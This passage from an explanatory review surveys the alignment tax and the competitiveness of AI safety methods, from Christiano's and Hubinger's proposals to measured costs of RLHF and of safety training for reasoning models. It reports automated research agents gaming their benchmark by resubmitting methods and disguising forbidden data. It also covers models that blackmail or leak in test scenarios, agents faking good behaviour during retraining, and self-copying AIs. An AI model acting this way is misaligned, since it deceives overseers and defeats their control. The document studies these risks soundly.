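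Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a leading developer would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. That solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, compared with roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in one published open pipeline. If this held for alignment as a whole, the alignment tax would be tiny. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on that same audit, which covered only ten failures.

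The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which includes "well-characterized", is more accurate because the agents need a benchmark to measure their progress. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect a different outcome for failures that nobody knows how to measure. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align, and this could happen even if the automated researchers were not trying to deceive anyone.

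Some of Chen and colleagues' agents cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and a few disguised forbidden training data. Monitoring caught them, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid it.

Speed may be the more serious problem for competitiveness. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so that each test takes much longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Developers would have to wait for alignment to catch up, and this delay would be a form of alignment tax.

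### Working on what scale will not fix

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the bitter lesson to choosing research problems. If computation keeps getting cheaper, work on a flaw that larger models won't have is wasted, so they wanted researchers to look for flaws that will remain, or appear, in later models.

They thought intuition was a poor guide to which flaws those are, so they measured it. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as reasoning and mathematics, and calculated one capability score per model. The score was the weighted combination of results that varied most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is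 the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
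| TAP | Resists jailbreak prompts written by another AI | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's own view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Benchmarks of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first four rows look much like ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. A company could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA result and call it progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They advised leaving problems that improve with capability to scaling and working on those like sycophancy, which was worse in more capable models.

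The correlations don't prove that scale causes the improvement. The companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce the same pattern. Ren and colleagues partly address this by testing base models, which haven't had chat training. TruthfulQA scores for these models still had a 69.7% correlation with capability.

The choice of metric also matters. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, meaning whether a model is right, for example, 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, a common metric, but a 20.1% correlation when measured by root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score partly rewards accuracy itself, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that scaling fixes calibration.

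Later researchers have run into the same difficulty. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Overall accuracy, counting safe and unsafe records equally, rose with general knowledge (a correlation of 0.71), but the ability to recognise harmless records hardly did (0.16). The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any correlation across a couple of dozen models. On another test, which placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (−0.44).

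*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models make unsafe choices in areas such as cybersecurity, found almost no correlation between safety and general quality (0.10). It measured quality by the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The later results support Ren and colleagues' view that some safety problems persist in more capable models, but they give less support to any fixed list of those problems.

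This advice helps researchers choose problems, and the competitiveness requirement helps them judge solutions, so they can follow both. For example, they could work on sycophancy because scale makes it worse, and look for a fix that keeps the model competitive. But the two conflict over methods that improve safety and capability together. Ren and colleagues count aligning models with human preferences as mostly capability work, because people prefer smarter assistants. Under the competitiveness requirement, a safety method that also makes the product better is ideal, because every developer will want it. Ren and colleagues come close to agreeing when they say they would welcome a technique that makes safety rise with scale, because researchers could move on to something else once developers had adopted it.

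Their method also depends on the current paradigm continuing. The correlations come from language models available in 2024, and if a different kind of AI becomes dominant, scale may fix different problems. Christiano's demand that methods work across techniques partly protects against this.

### Whether hand-made alignment will lose too

aelwood (2025), in *The second bitter lesson*, turned Sutton's argument against alignment research itself. Researchers hope that clever techniques will let them understand what an AI is planning and steer its incentives. aelwood thinks that this repeats the mistake of the chess researchers, who trusted in their own ingenuity, and that the general principle which will win out for incentives is natural selection. Companies will give AI agents more freedom, because freedom makes them useful. Freer agents will choose more of their own intermediate goals, such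 as securing resources. Among many competing agents, those that copy themselves most successfully will become the most common, whatever goals their makers gave them.

This doesn't follow from the bitter lesson. In Sutton's cases, the rival methods had the same goal, such as winning at chess, and the one that used more computation did better. Hand-made alignment would lose in that sense only if some scaled-up method produced better-aligned AI, which would be good news. The automated researchers that beat the human ideas are a small example. Natural selection doesn't aim at alignment, so it can't be a better way of achieving it. The pessimism comes from a separate claim, that people will lose control over which AIs multiply, and the history of chess and speech recognition is no evidence for that.

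The separate claim might still be true. At present, companies decide which models to run and customers decide which to pay for. This kind of selection can favour obedience, as dog breeding did, although it can also favour an AI that only looks obedient. If AIs came to copy themselves without anyone's permission, the competitiveness requirement would give much less protection than it seems to. Few companies would object to a 1% disadvantage, but it compounds when nobody limits the competition. If aligned AIs start as 99% of the population and multiply 1% more slowly per generation than the others, they are about 39% of it after 500 generations.

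*A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same essay. It proposes aligning AI through data and scale, with as little special machinery as possible. Today's models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of deceit and selfishness, and developers try to suppress the resulting behaviour afterwards. Under the proposal, a model would instead learn only from an enormous artificial dataset in which AIs always behave well. An AI that never saw bad behaviour would be unable to understand real people, so the dataset would also portray people as they are. Markers would always separate human speech from AI speech, and an AI would comment on whatever the humans do wrong.

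The post objects that, under current methods, a suitable prompt can bring back any behaviour that a model learned in its initial training. The proposed model would learn human deceit too, so its safety would depend on the markers reliably keeping it in the role of the AI. It is also uncertain how much it would cost to replace the ordinary training data with artificial text without making the model less capable. The post expects AI to do most of that work, but a rival could use the existing data for free.

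*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a pessimistic argument that makes better use of Sutton. It claims that the fastest path to more powerful AI will probably continue to reveal little about how the systems work, and that people are unlikely to align AI smarter than themselves without that understanding. The first claim follows from the bitter lesson, since search and learning produce systems whose workings nobody designed. Christiano and MIRI disagreed about the second, and the history of algorithms doesn't settle it.

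The post also claims that most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably makes AI more capable as well. Under the competitiveness requirement, that is a reason to do the research, because developers will adopt it willingly. But if the claim is right, the research also brings powerful AI closer, so a method could meet all of Christiano's demands and still leave less time to find out whether it works.

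## Kinds of competitiveness and proposals judged by them

Whether a safety method is competitive depends on what one measures. Suppose a company sells an AI that writes software, which it could build for $100 million if it ignored safety. To make the AI safe, the company spends another $10 million and three months on alignment training. It also runs a second model, as large as the first, that checks every program for hidden harm before the customer gets it. The programs are as good as the unsafe AI's, but each one takes twice as much computation.

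The method fails Christiano's formal test, which requires the share of resources used for alignment to shrink as systems grow. The company's checker is always as large as the model it checks, so alignment takes half of the computation at runtime, whatever the model's size.

Because the test concerns growth, a method can pass it while using far more resources than one that fails. A method that always takes 2% of the total fails, while one that takes *C*^0.9 units out of a total of *C* passes, although it uses 63% of the resources when *C* is 100 and 25% when *C* is a million. Its share falls below 2% only when *C* exceeds about 10^17. The test suits someone who worries about AI far beyond today's, but a company deciding what to release next year would choose the 2% method.

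*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its safe training procedure without losing the whole lead. It is performance competitive if the resulting AI would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote for AI Impacts, compared an AI system with its rivals. The system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if people can build it about as soon.

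Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the ability that a model loses through alignment. The development tax is what the developer spends on researchers, computation and human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release.

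| Measure | Result for the safe software writer |
|---|---|
| Christiano's formal test | Fails, because checking always takes half of the running computation |
| Training competitiveness | Passes if the company's lead is comfortably longer than three months |
| Performance competitiveness | Passes, if customers will pay for the extra computation |
| Cost competitiveness | Poor: 10% more to build and twice as much to run |
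| Date competitiveness | Three months behind |
| Performance tax | 100% |
| Development tax | 10% |
| Time-to-deployment tax | Three months |

The cost of the checker counts against cost competitiveness under Kokotajlo's definitions but is a performance tax under Leike's, because Leike measures lost ability by the extra computation needed to make up for it each time someone uses the model. If an aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it writes two answers and keeps the better, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the three extra answers, as in the two-answer case, gives 30%.

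In the discussion under *Three kinds of competitiveness* on the Alignment Forum, Christiano saw little need to separate performance from cost, since developers can usually trade one for the other. He preferred a single figure, "competitive with X% overhead". Even for nuclear weapons, he wrote, one can ask how much more a similarly destructive conventional bombing campaign would cost. He thought such figures worked best for small differences, because it is hard to imagine sensibly spending a thousand times more on an old technology. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate between performance and cost varies with the situation. In a slowly changing economy, an AI that is twice as intelligent might be worth as much as one at a quarter of the price. In a struggle between a few powers that all need good strategic advice, it might be worth as much as one at a hundredth of the price.

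### Which measure matters most

Kokotajlo sketched three futures to show how the kind of competitiveness that matters most can change, without claiming that any of them was likely. In one, an AI that reaches a certain level improves itself so fast that whoever has it gains control of the future. A project then loses if its AI arrives 100 days later, even if that AI is twice as capable and half as expensive. In another, billions of AI agents gradually fill the economy over several decades. Cost and performance decide which designs become common, and a delay of a few months hardly matters. In the last, several factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the one with the cleverest AI advisers wins, even if its AI is expensive.

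A safety method can therefore suit one of these futures but not another. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularisation, which changes an AI's design so that it avoids large effects on the world. He thought it cheap and fairly quick to develop, and good enough for most work in a gradually changing economy. But a world leader's adviser has to have large effects, so the method would be nearly useless to the scheming factions. He described these ratings as quick guesses.

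Kokotajlo also worried about every plan in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI. Some unaligned system will cut ethical corners that an aligned one won't, which gives it an advantage in cost or performance. Over decades, even a small advantage can decide the outcome. A very hurried competition is dangerous too, because aligning an AI takes time. He suggested that people should perhaps hope for a competition of intermediate length.

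How large a tax is acceptable also depends on what the AI is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch to another company's model. But an AI that does alignment research has no such customers. Suppose that, with no tax, the computation for this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might accept. Delay would still be a problem, because alignment research has to keep up with the AI it is meant to align.

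### Hubinger's eleven proposals

Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, judged eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI on his two measures of competitiveness and on two questions about safety. Outer alignment is whether people would like an AI that pursued the objective its developers trained it on. Inner alignment is whether the training produces an AI that pursues that objective. These questions correspond to the two dangers in Christiano's unaligned benchmark: a score that rewards things that only look good, and a network that has learned the wrong goal.

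All eleven proposals use the current paradigm. Hubinger left out plans for a different kind of AI and plans for global agreement not to build advanced AI, so his list already assumes much of what Christiano argued for in 2016. He also rejected doing nothing, which is safe in itself but leaves the world as it would have been anyway. He gave few definite verdicts and usually explained what would have to be true for a proposal to be competitive.

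Five of the eleven proposals are versions of Christiano's amplification. In the simplest, imitative amplification, each new model learns to copy the answers that a person gives with help from the previous model. A town might ask how to secure its water supply for the next 30 years. The person splits this into questions about rainfall, population and the price of pipes, asks the model each one, and combines the answers. The next model learns to answer the whole question at once, and the person can then use it to answer parts of a larger question. In each round, the person inspects the new model for deception, with help from the previous one, before relying on it.

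If this training worked perfectly and went on forever, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people who consult each other. Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH matters for safety because people are easier to reason about than an arbitrary network that has learned to earn a reward.

Hubinger thought that imitating human language would probably be an efficient way to train an AI for demanding intellectual work, such as making general decisions, but not for fine motor control. He therefore expected imitative amplification to be training-competitive if people mostly want advanced AI for intellectual work. It could still fail if the inspections were too hard to pass, for example because the models were too opaque. Its performance competitiveness depends on what the tree of people can do. The tree can do whatever people need if a person can always break a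 hard task into easier ones, but not if some tasks need a flash of insight that no such tree can reproduce.

Several other proposals on the list change amplification to make it more competitive, but the changes tend to weaken the argument that it is safe. One trains the model on the approval of the person and the earlier model, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. The model can then come up with ideas that nobody would have had, but it can also learn to write convincing nonsense. Another adds a reinforcement learning reward, which gives the model more to learn from and teaches it to plan over many steps but may also teach it to trick the person it advises. The reward also makes it harder to keep the model myopic, meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, regardless of the answer's consequences. Hubinger liked myopia because a model that ignores later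 consequences has no reason to deceive anyone to bring them about.

In Hubinger's version of debate, the two debaters are copies of one model. Each can question earlier copies of its opponent, inspect its opponent's internal workings, and win by showing the judge signs of deception. Developers had already trained very strong programs for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft by having them play against themselves, so he thought this kind of training might be fairly competitive. But debate needs a human judge, unlike those games, so the model gets far less practice from the same effort. A developer could train another model to predict the judge's decisions, but the debaters might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

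Debate has the best theoretical case for performance. A judge with limited time can check the solutions to some problems by reading them, as with a completed Sudoku, but other problems may have solutions far too long for anyone to read. A proof shows that in a debate with cross-examination, perfect debaters can convince such a judge of the right answer even to these harder problems, because the judge only has to look at the point in dispute. The comparable result for two of the rival proposals covers only problems whose solutions the judge can read. Hubinger took this as a sign that debate might be considerably more capable, but added that no real debater is perfect, so the difference might be very small in practice.

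STEM AI is a model trained only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, with tools to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. It never learns how people think, so it should be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger thought its training competitiveness depended on whether machine learning would handle hard scientific problems as well as it handled language. Restricting the model to these subjects seriously limits its performance, although curing major diseases or developing new materials could bring larger benefits than any other advanced AI.

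He also objected that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that can't help with alignment research, because it is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people. A team that used it might speed up technology, including the building of other AI, without learning how to align that AI. STEM AI could therefore do very well on performance and still leave the world in more danger.

In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data, check that it only predicts and does not search for ways to reach a goal, and then study its internal workings to find out what it has learned. The model itself doesn't act. Doctors might train one on patient records, for example, find in it a combination of blood measurements that signals a disease years early, and then decide what to do about it. Hubinger took the success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as evidence that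 training powerful predictors would be competitive. How much it would cost to extract their knowledge was, and remains, an open question.

His biggest doubt about microscope AI was its performance, since a human has to make every decision. It can't help with the many small decisions for which a human is too expensive, such as how to answer each customer of an online shop. But if people mostly want advanced AI for a small number of important decisions, such as those a chief executive makes, humans informed by microscope AI might compete quite well. Some customers might pay extra to deal with a human.

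STEM AI and microscope AI show how much Hubinger's measures differ from Christiano's requirement. Christiano compares a safe system with the best AI that anyone could build, which can do scientific research, run companies and handle customers. Both proposals fall far short of that, and both rule out particular techniques or uses. Hubinger compares a proposal with the jobs that people want done, so either could pass if the important jobs are few. He also allows a team to use part of its lead for safety, whereas Christiano wants safety to put a system at almost no disadvantage. A researcher who used only Christiano's standard would reject both proposals immediately, without asking what people need advanced AI for.

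### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

In the discussion under *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Christiano wrote that he wanted training and using a model with iterated amplification to cost about 10% more than training and using an unaligned one. That is plausible if the reward takes little computation compared with training the model, or if the developer needs to calculate it for only a minority of the model's attempts. He called the feasibility of this goal a big open question, and he thought the best version available in 2020 would be neither competitive nor safe at larger scale.

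Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubted that it ever would be. His main criticisms are in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), which MIRI published with Christiano's replies inserted.

Yudkowsky liked the central idea. An AI that imitated a decent person exactly would be as safe as that person, which isn't true of an AI that has learned to win the person's approval. For example, it is easy to test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to test whether it does *only* this, and doesn't also make the computer's memory send out phone signals. A careless team can train on the easy test alone, while Yudkowsky thought that problems of this kind could plausibly delay a careful team by two years. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid the problem, because it would add nothing that the programmer wouldn't.

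Imitating something exactly is harder than surpassing it. Building a program that beats a great Go player is easier than building one whose moves a scholar can't tell from the player's. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate even a dull person faithfully for one day would already be very powerful. Somebody else could have built a dangerous AI before then, so exact imitation would come too late. A rougher imitation might come sooner, but if it only has to look human to an observer, it can hide anything the observer wouldn't notice.

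Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. He expected imperfect imitators to make plenty of mistakes, but wanted to keep their lower intelligence from making them hostile. An overseer smarter than the model, with some access to its internal workings, would look for harmful side effects. Other techniques would search for situations where the model would behave worst. In the exchange MIRI published, he conceded that if someone convinced him that either part of this plan was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

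Much of Yudkowsky's argument about cost concerned an earlier idea of Christiano's for getting honest imitations from untrusted AIs. A developer would train a million different AIs to predict what a person would write, and ask a real person whenever their predictions disagreed. Dishonest predictors would gradually lose credibility and drop out.

Yudkowsky estimated how long this would take. Suppose a hostile predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a harmful message. It has to take that probability away from the messages a person might really send, so each comparison with a real message lowers its odds by about one part in a million. A million comparisons reduce its odds by a factor of only about 2.7, and reducing them by a factor of 1,000 takes seven million. He doubled this to 14 million because some of a million predictors would be lucky. Each comparison requires a person to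 think for a day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years. Running a million predictors would also multiply the computation by a million.

Christiano guessed that a clever scheme would need only a few comparisons for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors and preferred methods that look inside a model. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be impractical. Yudkowsky, a critic of the method, thought that a slowdown of about 20 times might be bearable, but Christiano, its inventor, wrote that even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky's greater tolerance is consistent with MIRI's strategy, which relied on a project with a large lead.

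The disagreement about capability is harder to settle. Yudkowsky imagined workers who each exist for one day, start knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. They might do it by following a procedure that none of them understands, like clerks who each apply one page of a rulebook. But then their good intentions wouldn't make the result safe, because nobody would know what it was for. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work, and that experiments could help settle the question.

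A reader in the comments accepted that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, might well match one scientist thinking for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist who had a week, unless they became components of a machine. Even the first arrangement takes about 1,900 years of thinking to do one year's work.

Amplification can be competitive despite such ratios only if the trained model finds a shortcut to the answer the whole group would have reached. Hubinger noticed that such a shortcut weakens the safety argument. The overseer is always at least as strong as the group the model learns to imitate, but a model that compresses the group's work may become stronger than the group, and so perhaps stronger than its overseer.

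### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Yudkowsky's doubts were mostly about imitation, but Kokotajlo had a more general worry. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, from late 2019, he conjectured that the most capable AI will combine the best algorithms, training objectives and training environments, and that an AI missing any of these will suffer a major penalty.

Kokotajlo imagined that the best route to general intelligence was to evolve a population of huge neural networks in a varied collection of video games. After some years the networks are as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and later as a person of below-average intelligence. A team that wants to use debate for safety can train a network from scratch to win debates, but that network will be much less capable than the best ones because it has never played the games. Or the team can retrain a network that has played them. By then, that network may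 be what researchers call a misaligned optimiser, one that actively looks for ways to reach goals its developers didn't intend. If it understands that it is being retrained, it may behave well in debates to protect those goals. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive safety schemes would have to create misaligned optimisers on purpose and then try to align them.

Christiano suggested training an agent together with a question-answerer that knows whatever the agent knows, so that every training step improves both. This requires that a network able to play StarCraft and answer questions about its play be only slightly larger than one that just plays, and that training it take only slightly longer. He thought the first reasonably likely and the second probable. Kokotajlo wondered whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would have been nearly as good if it had also had to learn to answer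 questions. They agreed that this was an empirical question.

Christiano also thought that retraining a finished agent to answer questions might produce answers less intelligent than the agent itself, because the question-answerer couldn't draw on what the agent had learned from its main task. An overseer relying on these answers might fail to recognise a bad plan. If Christiano is right, training for both purposes at once is cheaper and also better for oversight.

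Another commenter objected that Kokotajlo had shown how misaligned optimisers might arise by accident, not that competitive schemes must create them. Kokotajlo accepted this and moderated his claim in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. The dilemma wouldn't arise if the most capable AI were not an agent, as might happen with a network that only predicts the next word of a text. He doubted that prediction would reliably produce such networks, but hoped it would.

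### Whether language is enough

Hubinger replied to the dilemma that amplification and debate rest on a bet, seldom stated by their supporters, that an AI trained only on language will be competitive. He argued that language contains enough structure to teach high-level thinking, and that people can do without skills such as fine motor control in their first advanced AI, especially if its main job is to help build the next one. In the discussion under *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, he called this probably true. Christiano was sceptical that a model could stay competitive by learning only to predict natural text or human demonstrations, but he had no strong view on whether the data had to include anything besides language.

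The success of language models since 2020 supports much of Hubinger's argument. The leading general-purpose systems grew out of networks that learned to predict text, and they now write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Developers got much further with human writing, which imitative amplification also needs, than with video games, though in 2019 Kokotajlo could reasonably imagine that video games were the best route to general intelligence. The importance of human writing has made STEM AI less attractive, because leaving out everything about people would also leave out most of the text from which the leading systems learned.

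It has also weakened the dilemma. Kokotajlo later commented under *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* that language models trained only to predict text mostly don't seem to be agents or to be aware of their situation. He thought some doubt had been justified, but less than he had felt.

Christiano's scepticism about imitation has held up too. Developers now supplement prediction with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the resulting reasoning models do much better at coding, mathematics and science than models without this training. An imitative amplification scheme that used no such rewards would probably fall well short of today's unaligned benchmark. The versions with an added reward would do better, but they would lose the simple argument that the finished AI behaves like a tree of people.

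Reinforcement learning also brings back part of Kokotajlo's dilemma. Training on prediction gives developers a capable model that is probably not an agent, but they then train it to act over many steps and reward it for success, the kind of training that worried him. If they leave alignment until afterwards, they risk having to retrain an agent that already has goals of its own. They can train for capability and alignment together, as Christiano proposed, but only if the alignment training doesn't make the agent much worse at its work.

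## What safety methods have cost in practice

Since 2021, researchers have measured how much ability language models lose when developers train or build them to be safer. Training on human feedback added less than 2% to the computation that went into one of OpenAI's models, and large models often did better on tests afterwards. By contrast, networks that people can read almost like a circuit diagram need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability.

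### Training on human feedback

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, got a first estimate at Anthropic by putting a long prompt before the user's text. The prompt held 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so the model kept behaving like that assistant. Askell and colleagues called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, a broader definition than Christiano's.

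The prompt was tested on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python functions, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size. This loss is hard to interpret because changing the format of the Lambada questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

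A prompt this long also uses computation every time the model runs and reduces how much other text the model can consider at once. So Askell and colleagues trained models to respond without the prompt as they would with it. On many of the tests this worked about as well as using the prompt, but people comparing the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

The industry adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each step. In some conversations the workers brought ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more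 harmful answer. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgements, then used it to train the chat model through reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues compared the trained models with raw ones, which had only learned to predict text, on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The small trained models did much worse than the raw ones, which the researchers described as severe "alignment taxes." The trained models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the raw ones when given no examples, and equally well when given a few solved examples first. These large models did worse only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

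The difference between the two conditions suggests that much of the gain wasn't new ability. The raw model caught up when given a few solved examples, which showed it what kind of answer people want. RLHF seems mostly to have taught the large models to use, without examples, abilities they already had.

RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code, and it could be combined with summarisation training without harming either. But the two goals of alignment training, helpfulness and harmlessness, sometimes conflicted. A model trained only to predict which answers people find helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which are harmless, because the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery, for example, is a harmful one. Training on both kinds of judgement largely solved this, and larger models handled the mixture better. Bai and colleagues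 warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions, since tests of only their smaller models would have suggested that RLHF makes models less capable.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Leike, applied a similar method to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning trained it to produce answers that they would rank highly. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

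InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of answering questions about a text (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible way to continue a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and, like Christiano, worried that it gives people an incentive to use unaligned models that are better at these tasks.

OpenAI repaired most of the damage that reinforcement learning did to InstructGPT's test scores by mixing two kinds of training. Some updates pushed the model towards answers that the contractors liked, while others raised the probability it gave to ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, to preserve its earlier skills. This reduced the drop in scores on every test and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and the contractors liked its answers just as much. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, a later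 version of SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the starting model was simpler but worked less well. The model earned a much lower reward and never fully recovered on DROP and SQuAD.

The final training runs added less than 2% to the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine that does 10^15 calculations per second. Training the model to imitate the contractors took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Ouyang and colleagues judged that even with the contractors' data and the experimental runs included, the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's. Christiano's formal test depends on whether the share shrinks as models grow, which can't be determined from one model.

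Later work confirmed the loss and showed that developers can reduce it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax and found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. InstructGPT fell behind in much the same areas. None of Bai and colleagues' seven tests involved translation, which may partly explain why they found so little loss. Of the remedies Lin and colleagues tried, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best and was one of the simplest, though a slight loss remained.

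### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a leading open reasoning model in January 2025, trained it first to reason and then to be helpful and harmless. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of this sequence to find out how the second stage affects the reasoning ability gained in the first.

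Huang and colleagues mainly studied s1.1-32B, a chat model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to reason. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, making five passes through the set. They used two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each refusal follows a short thought with fixed wording. In SafeChain, from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, a long chain of reasoning leads up to the answer.

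They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
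| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training raised the average score by 22.6 points and more than tripled the share of harmful answers. SafeChain halved that share but lowered the average score by 7.1 points, about a third of the gain from reasoning training, and the model was still more harmful than the original chat model. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered the average score by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training.

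The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs. In Leike's terms, the development tax was close to zero and the performance tax was heavy, so a developer who looked only at the computation used would have missed the loss in performance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models made from the same chat model, measuring reasoning only with GPQA. The one trained by DeepSeek lost 15.2 points with DirectRefusal but only 1.0 with SafeChain. SafeChain's reasoning came from another DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data harms reasoning less when it resembles what the model would have written anyway. SafeChain also improved safety less, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO32B, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

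These numbers probably overstate how much capability a careful developer would lose. The training sets contained only harmful questions, without ordinary problems to preserve the model's other skills. Ouyang and colleagues had found and fixed roughly the same mistake in 2022. Jiang and colleagues had reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues couldn't reproduce this on theirs. The averages are also imprecise because AIME24, with only 30 questions, counts as much as MATH500, with 500. SafeChain's drop from 40% to 30% on AIME24 is a difference of only three questions.

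Some questions in this kind of test are not dangerous. Huang and colleagues give the example of a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The reasoning model thought at length and answered correctly. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but gave the wrong word.

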